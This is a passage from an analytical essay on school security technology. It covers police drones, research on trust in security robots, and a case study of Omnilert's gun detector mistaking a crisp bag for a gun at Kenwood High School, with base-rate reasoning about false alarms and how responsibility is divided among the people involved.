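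The knife Marston mentioned shows how the argument might apply in a school. If a pupil with a knife steps towards an officer, she may have to act immediately to protect herself. If he steps towards a drone and nobody else is near, he endangers only what Marston called a "lump of plastic". The pilot can back away, keep talking and keep the boy in view until someone who knows him arrives. Pepper gel would be justifiable if he moved towards a classroom with people in it. A written policy could forbid pilots to use force merely to protect a drone.

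### Officers also make mistakes

Real officers can do much worse than the calm and competent one assumed in the comparison so far. Hundreds of armed officers went to the school in Uvalde and failed to stop the gunman for over an hour. During the 2018 shooting in Parkland, Florida, the school's deputy stayed outside the building while the gunman killed people inside. Prosecutors charged the deputy with child neglect, and a jury acquitted him in 2023. Drone pilots don't need that kind of courage, because the gunman can't shoot them.

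Fear also makes officers inaccurate. A 2008 study of New York's police by the research organisation RAND found that officers hit their target with about 18% of their shots in gunfights and about 30% when nobody shot back. A badly aimed burst of pepper gel in a school corridor would do far less harm than a stray bullet.

The evidence on bias is more mixed. In *Across the Thin Blue Line* (2007), Joshua Correll and colleagues had police officers and members of the public play a computer game in which they had to shoot armed men and spare unarmed ones. Both groups were quicker to decide correctly when an armed man was black or an unarmed man was white, but the officers' final decisions to shoot showed much less bias than the public's. Distance wouldn't free the human pilots in Austin from prejudice, and they might even rely more on appearance, since they don't know the pupils.

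Officers who use force wrongly also often escape punishment. American police shoot and kill about 1,000 people a year. Philip Stinson, a criminologist who tracks such cases, counted only about 100 officers charged with murder or manslaughter between 2005 and 2019, and about a third of them were convicted. Many of the shootings were lawful, so these figures don't show what share of wrongdoers went free, but they make it hard to claim that having a named officer guarantees accountability.

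Ronald Arkin's point that a military robot can wait before using force because it doesn't have to protect itself also applies to police drones. The drones also record what they see, but a recording helps only if someone outside the company can get it. The Flock cases show that a log does little good when the only people who read it approve of what it records.

People might also use force more readily when they are safe from harm. Jay Stanley of the American Civil Liberties Union told Straight Arrow News that police would overuse armed drones, as he says they have overused Tasers. In *The Introduction of Tasers and Police Use of Force* (2018), Bocar Ba and Jeffrey Grogger studied what happened after Chicago gave Tasers to ordinary patrol officers in 2010. Total use of force rose at first, then fell below its earlier level after about two years. Fewer officers were injured, but the number of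 injured civilians didn't change, and the researchers found no sign that police used their guns less. These findings partly support Stanley, though the overall increase in force was temporary.

If the same happened with drones, pilots would use them against people with knives and in fights well before they used them against a gunman. Florida could check this by requiring the company to report every launch, including false alarms, with the reason for it and any force used. Some false alarms could come from automated gun detectors, since Marston has said that alerts may come from a school's existing technology.

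### What the public thinks of robots that use force

Good evidence on public trust is scarce, and the closest experiments concern guard robots rather than police robots. In *Trusting Robocop*, David Gallimore and colleagues (2019) showed 200 Americans a video of an autonomous robot checking visitors' credentials. The robot used a non-lethal weapon on one of three visitors, and the researchers deliberately left it unclear whether the robot or the visitor was at fault. Women trusted the robot more than men did and rated it as more trustworthy.

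Some of the same researchers ran a larger experiment with 320 people, reported in *Trusting Autonomous Security Robots* (Joseph Lyons and colleagues, 2021). They varied what participants learned about the robot's reliability and its stated intentions towards people. Reliability affected how much participants trusted the robot, and stated intentions affected how trustworthy they thought it was. Participants were also more willing to see such robots in military settings than in public places.

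Only about 20 people saw each of the experiment's 16 combinations of reliability and intention, too few to show much about how the two interact. Watching a video is also very different from standing in front of an armed robot. The effect of stated intentions is a little worrying, since a manufacturer can easily program a robot to say it wants to protect people. In Baier's terms, the participants may have credited a machine with good will that only its makers could have.

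We can't tell from either study how pupils and parents will feel about drones that a person flies. Florida plans to ask pupils, parents and school staff whether they feel safer. Nicole Lawrence's child attends a Georgia high school that the state had approached about the drones. She learned of the plan from the local television news, and told The Philadelphia Inquirer that she was unsure the drones would work but willing to give them a chance.

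A survey that asks only about feeling safer could mislead the state, because people may feel safer even if the drones don't work. The state would learn more by telling some respondents, chosen at random, that the drones have never stopped a real attack and that pilots may use force before the police agree. If these respondents supported the drones much less than the others did, the state would know that the others had approved of the drones without understanding how they work.

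## The gun detector at Kenwood High School

An automated gun detector uses no force itself, but it can bring armed police to a school. That happened on 20 October 2025 at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, where software from Omnilert, a Virginia company, flagged a bag of crisps as a gun. The school district's safety staff cancelled the alert within about two minutes, but police still came and held four pupils at gunpoint.

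Maryland's Inspector General for Education, whose office investigates complaints about public schools, reported on the case the following month. The four pupils, all black, filed a lawsuit on 17 November 2026. No court has yet tested their allegations.

### From the camera to the police

Omnilert's software runs on the cameras a school already has. According to The Baltimore Banner, it searches the images for people and the objects around them, and sends an alert if it finds a possible gun. Omnilert said in a press release that the software also looks for behaviour typical of gun violence and doesn't use face recognition. The software therefore has a narrow function, which is to look for guns that a camera can see. Its purpose is to give a school time to react before anyone shoots.

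Baltimore County introduced the system in 2023 and has a three-year, $2.6 million contract that ends in 2027. The district said the system used more than 7,000 cameras, while the inspector counted 9,500.

According to Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), staff in the district's safety department review each alert and either validate it and notify the police, or cancel it, in which case nobody should take further action. Principals and some other staff also receive the alerts and cancellations, but only for their information.

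### The evening of 20 October

IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun, Sending Armed Police* summarises the allegations in the pupils' complaint, which adds several details to the district's official timeline.

| Time | What happened | Source |
|---|---|---|
| About 6:30 p.m. | Taki Allen, 16, and three friends are outside the school after football practice, waiting for a lift home | Complaint |
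| Shortly before 7:04 | The software flags Allen's bag of Doritos with 90% confidence; Omnilert's monitoring team looks at an image and approves the alert | Complaint |
| 7:04 | Omnilert issues the alert to the district | District |
| 7:05–7:06 | Two district safety officials and a police sergeant review the alert and cancel it | Both |
| 7:17 | The principal, Kate Smith, reports the alert to the police officer assigned to the school, who calls the local precinct | District |
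| 7:21 | The police send officers | Complaint |
| 7:23 | The first officer arrives | District |

The principal had opened the alert from a text message, followed a link to the video and enlarged the picture. The inspector found that someone doing this on a phone could overlook the text cancelling the alert. According to the Banner, the principal noticed it only after the police told her the school grounds were clear. UA.News' *US students sue over AI weapon alert triggered by chips*, which relays a report by the technology site Ars Technica, says she had told the school's officer that the object "might not" be a weapon.

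At least six police cars came. The complaint says that officers, many with their guns drawn, ordered all four boys to their knees, handcuffed them and searched them. PC Gamer reports that about three minutes passed before officers noticed the Doritos bag in a bin and worked out what had happened. The New Republic's *Cops Detained Teens at Gunpoint After AI Misidentified Bag of Chips* quotes an officer who thanked the boys for not running away, because "that would have been a real problem". A month later Allen was in therapy and avoiding the benches where he had been sitting.

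The accounts differ on several points. CBS News' *Baltimore County students sue over AI system that mistook Doritos bag* says the police searched only one of the boys. It also implies that the safety department cancelled the alert after the search, which contradicts the district's timeline and the complaint.

Omnilert blamed the software's mistake on the lighting, the colours on the bag and the way Allen was holding it, according to Campus Safety's *Bag of Chips Mistaken for Gun by Maryland High School*. The inspector's report attributes the alert to the position and angle of Allen's hand, which was near his hip and held something that stuck out slightly beyond his fingers. In both explanations, the software responded to features that often occur with a gun but also occur without one.

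The most important disagreement is about whether the principal knew of the cancellation. WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police* reports that the lawsuit accuses her of overriding it, but the inspector found that she hadn't seen it.

### Why most alerts can be false

Almost everyone who walks past a school camera is unarmed, so even a very accurate detector will mostly raise false alarms. Let *p* be the proportion of people on camera who are holding a visible gun (the base rate), *s* the proportion of those guns that the detector catches, and *f* the proportion of harmless people it wrongly flags. Then

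share of alerts that are real = (p × s) ÷ [p × s + (1 − p) × f].

Here is an example with invented numbers. A million people pass a district's cameras in a year, and ten of them are holding guns. The detector catches 90% of the guns and wrongly flags one harmless person in 1,000.

Real alerts: 10 × 0.9 = 9

False alerts: 999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000

Share of alerts that are real: 9 ÷ (9 + 1,000) ≈ 0.9%

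More than 99% of the alerts are false, even though the detector is right about 99.9% of the harmless people. If 10,000 of the million people were holding guns, the same detector would produce 9,000 real alerts and 990 false ones, so about 90% would be real. A company that tests its software on pictures in which guns are common can therefore report excellent results from which a school can learn very little.

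The 90% confidence rating in the complaint doesn't mean there was a 90% chance that Allen had a gun. Suppose the developers set the scale using pictures, half of which showed guns, and nine in ten of the pictures rated 90% did show one. The rating would then multiply the odds of a gun by nine. In the imaginary district, where one person in 100,000 holds a gun, that would raise the chance to only about one in 11,000.

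The real figures from Baltimore County resemble the invented ones. The inspector reported that staff had received thousands of alerts since 2023, and that fewer than 1% required them to call the police. WSVN's *Maryland high students filed lawsuit after chips bag triggered armed police response* reports that the lawsuit describes the rest as false positives that did not need a police response. News reports often shorten this to say that 99% of the alerts were false.

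The inspector's figure measures what staff had to do about the alerts, which isn't quite the same as how often the software was wrong. A toy pistol or a police officer's gun could set off an understandable or even correct alert that didn't require a call to the police. The figure also doesn't count guns the software missed. It does suggest that Omnilert's reviewers filter out too few alerts. If they checked all these alerts first, as the complaint says they checked this one, they still passed on more than 99 unnecessary alerts for each one that needed the police.

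The pupils' lawyer, Lon Engel, told WMAR-2 News that the county has 12 false positives a day. At that rate, each of the 9,500 cameras would average one false alarm roughly every two years. Each camera would seem reliable, but the safety department would still have to deal with more than 4,000 false alarms a year.

Careful human review can make the alerts much more useful. If reviewers in the invented example cancelled 99% of the false alerts and none of the real ones, ten false alerts and nine real ones would remain, so about half would be worth a police response. At Kenwood, however, the police responded to an alert that the reviewers had already rejected. Reviewers who see many false alarms can also start cancelling alerts out of habit and miss a real one, which is the opposite of automation bias.

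### The question of racial bias

The inspector found no sign that the software was biased, explaining that it looks for objects and ignores race and gender. Allen's grandfather, Lamont Davis, still believes that race played a part. The inspector's explanation doesn't fully settle the question, because software that isn't given a person's race can still make more mistakes about one group, for instance if its training pictures contained few people from that group. To rule this out, an investigator would need to compare false alerts for black and white pupils in similar conditions.

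Davis also asked whether the principal would have gone to the police about white pupils. A finding about software can't answer that question. The Public Justice Center (2025), a civil-rights group in Maryland, pointed out that black pupils make up 39% of the district's enrolment but receive 62% of its suspensions. These figures are a reason to ask, but they don't show why this principal went to the police.

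### The gun the software didn't see

Nine months before the Kenwood incident, a system from the same company, Omnilert, was running at Antioch High School in Nashville, Tennessee, but sent no warning about a real gun. On 22 January 2025 Solomon Henderson, a 17-year-old pupil there, shot and killed a 16-year-old girl in the cafeteria, wounded another pupil and then killed himself. Undark's *As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist* reports that he fired ten shots within 17 seconds.

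Omnilert says the gun never came into view of a camera that was running its software. "This is not a case of the firearm not being recognized by the system," a spokesman told reporters, according to Gizmodo. That explanation covers only the recognition software, but detection also depends on where a school's cameras are and which of them run it. The company has since advised schools to turn on gun detection on every eligible camera where they can. These cameras still cannot see a pistol in a bag or under a coat.

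Reviewing an alert can also take too long. At Kenwood, the district's staff took a minute or two. If a camera at Antioch had first picked up the gun as Henderson began to fire, the shooting would have ended before such a review did. The software is more useful when an attacker carries a gun openly for some time before using it. Omnilert's chief executive, Dave Fraser, has argued that this is common, and that the gunmen at Uvalde and Sandy Hook were outside and visible on camera.

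Scanners at the school entrance can find hidden weapons, but they also raise many false alarms. Baltimore City, a separate school district from Baltimore County, has scanners made by Evolv in 27 high schools. CBS News' *False alarms, cost with AI weapons detection system in schools* reports that 14,000 people pass through them each morning and about 30% set off an alert, or about 4,200 alerts a day. Nearly all are for things like laptops and drink cans. The scanners found no weapons in one school year and one BB gun in the next. The district's chief of staff said the scanners seemed to be a deterrent, but finding so little could also mean that pupils weren't bringing weapons anyway or that the scanners had missed them.

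Elsewhere, Evolv's scanners have found a loaded gun in a pupil's backpack, but in 2022 they failed to stop a pupil from bringing a hunting knife into a school in Utica, New York, where he stabbed a classmate. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices false advertising, accused the company of exaggerating what its scanners could detect. A 2024 settlement barred Evolv from making unsupported claims and required it to let some schools cancel their contracts.

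There is almost no independent evidence that AI gun detection prevents shootings. Beidi Dong, a criminologist at George Mason University who co-wrote a 2024 paper on the subject, told Undark that the algorithms work well from a scientific standpoint but that nobody yet knows how well they work in real schools. ZeroEyes, a competitor of Omnilert, says it has identified more than 1,000 guns, but that number includes fake ones, and detecting a gun doesn't necessarily prevent a shooting.

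ZeroEyes has human analysts check every detection before it alerts anyone, but a middle school in Oviedo, Florida, still went into lockdown after the system flagged a clarinet. Jacobs reports in *A Florida school went into lockdown after AI flagged a clarinet* that the school district pays $250,000 for the service but wouldn't say whether it had ever stopped a real threat.

Shootings are too rare to provide a test of the software, as with the school drones, but a district could measure how many guns its system misses by having someone carry replicas past the cameras while the school is closed. If districts published those results along with their false alarms, others could at least compare the products before buying.

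### Many people, each with a part

At first, Omnilert said that "the system operated as designed" (CBS News, *A.I. gun detection false alarm at school*), and the district's superintendent, Myriam Rogers, said that the program "did what it was supposed to do", which was to send an alert for people to check.

Those statements fairly describe the first two minutes. But the district had also configured the system to notify administrators and police, so this alert went to five people from the schools and ten from the police. Any of them could act on the original alert after the safety department had cancelled it, which was also a weakness in the design.

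When many people contribute to a harm, it can be hard to say who is responsible. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). He proposed asking what each person's actions or omissions contributed, and whether ignorance or compulsion excuses them, instead of blaming only the person at the top or blaming an organisation so generally that no individual has to answer. Ignorance is a weaker excuse for people who should have found out.

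The Kenwood case has no responsibility gap, because people made every decision after the software flagged the bag. But it is hard to divide the responsibility among them.

Omnilert can fairly be held responsible for its reviewers' decision to forward the picture. If the complaint is right, three officials recognised a bag of crisps in the alert within two minutes. The company has also advertised that its software "distinguishes guns from inert objects". But Omnilert didn't call the police, and it had passed the alert to people whose job was to check it.

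The safety officials judged the alert correctly and quickly. They could have called the school to make sure the principal knew, but the procedure didn't require it. The complaint nevertheless names one of them, the district's executive director of school safety, as a defendant.

The principal took the alert to a police officer 13 minutes after it was issued, although the district expected her to deal with its safety staff. She seems to have had doubts about the alert. Her best excuse is that she had missed the cancellation and, according to UA.News, had never been trained on Omnilert. The district told the inspector that principals had received training in person, but it produced no attendance records. If a court finds that she knew about the cancellation, she loses most of this excuse. The complaint quotes messages in which she laughed about the incident afterwards. These may influence a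 jury, but they did not cause the search.

The school's officer could have asked whether the safety department had validated the alert. He passed it on instead, and some of the uncertainty was lost. The principal had reportedly written that the object might not be a weapon, but the officers who drove to Kenwood were responding to a report of a "suspicious person with a weapon".

Baltimore County's police said their officers "responded appropriately and proportionally based on the information provided", according to eSecurity Planet's *AI Misfire*. This defends the officers better than it defends their department, since a police sergeant had helped to cancel the alert and Omnilert had sent the cancellation to everyone who received the original. The complaint also alleges that the officers had the picture of Allen and didn't look at it before they drew their guns, which, if true, would make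 the officers themselves much more to blame.

The district probably bears the largest share of responsibility, because no one else involved could have fixed all three problems. It decided who would receive alerts, it was in charge of training its principals, and it could have agreed with the police on what to do about a cancelled alert.

### What the inspector recommended

The inspector advised the district to reconsider how many people receive alerts and to train its executive staff and the county police twice a year. The inspector also recommended that staff use Omnilert's app instead of text messages, so that everyone sees alerts in the same format. The report warned that the district loses control of the alert notifications once the police are involved, according to WMAR-2 News' *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*.

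The district said it would adopt the recommendations and had retrained all its administrators and its police partners that November. It also said the report confirmed its account. In November 2026 the district was still using Omnilert in every school, according to TMZ's *Baltimore School District Stands by A.I. Gun Detection System After Doritos Mix-Up* (2026).

Omnilert apologised after the pupils sued, saying that what happened to them "should not have happened". It defended its practice of alerting people to anything that could be a firearm, arguing that missing a real gun would be worse, and said that "a canceled alert must stay canceled". But it hasn't accepted that its own part was a mistake.

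The Public Justice Center wanted the district to hold the principal accountable, and to dismiss her if an investigation justified it. Dismissing her wouldn't by itself stop the next principal from missing a text message. The app and a shorter list of recipients should make missed messages less likely. Training helps only if people remember it when they think they see a gunman.

The pupils are asking for damages and for a court order suspending the use of Omnilert until the district improves its training and has procedures to prevent responses to cancelled alerts. Police dispatchers could, for example, check the status of any Omnilert alert before they send armed officers. The check would have to take seconds, and it should apply only to reports based on the software, so that a teacher who sees a gun doesn't have to wait for anyone to validate her report.
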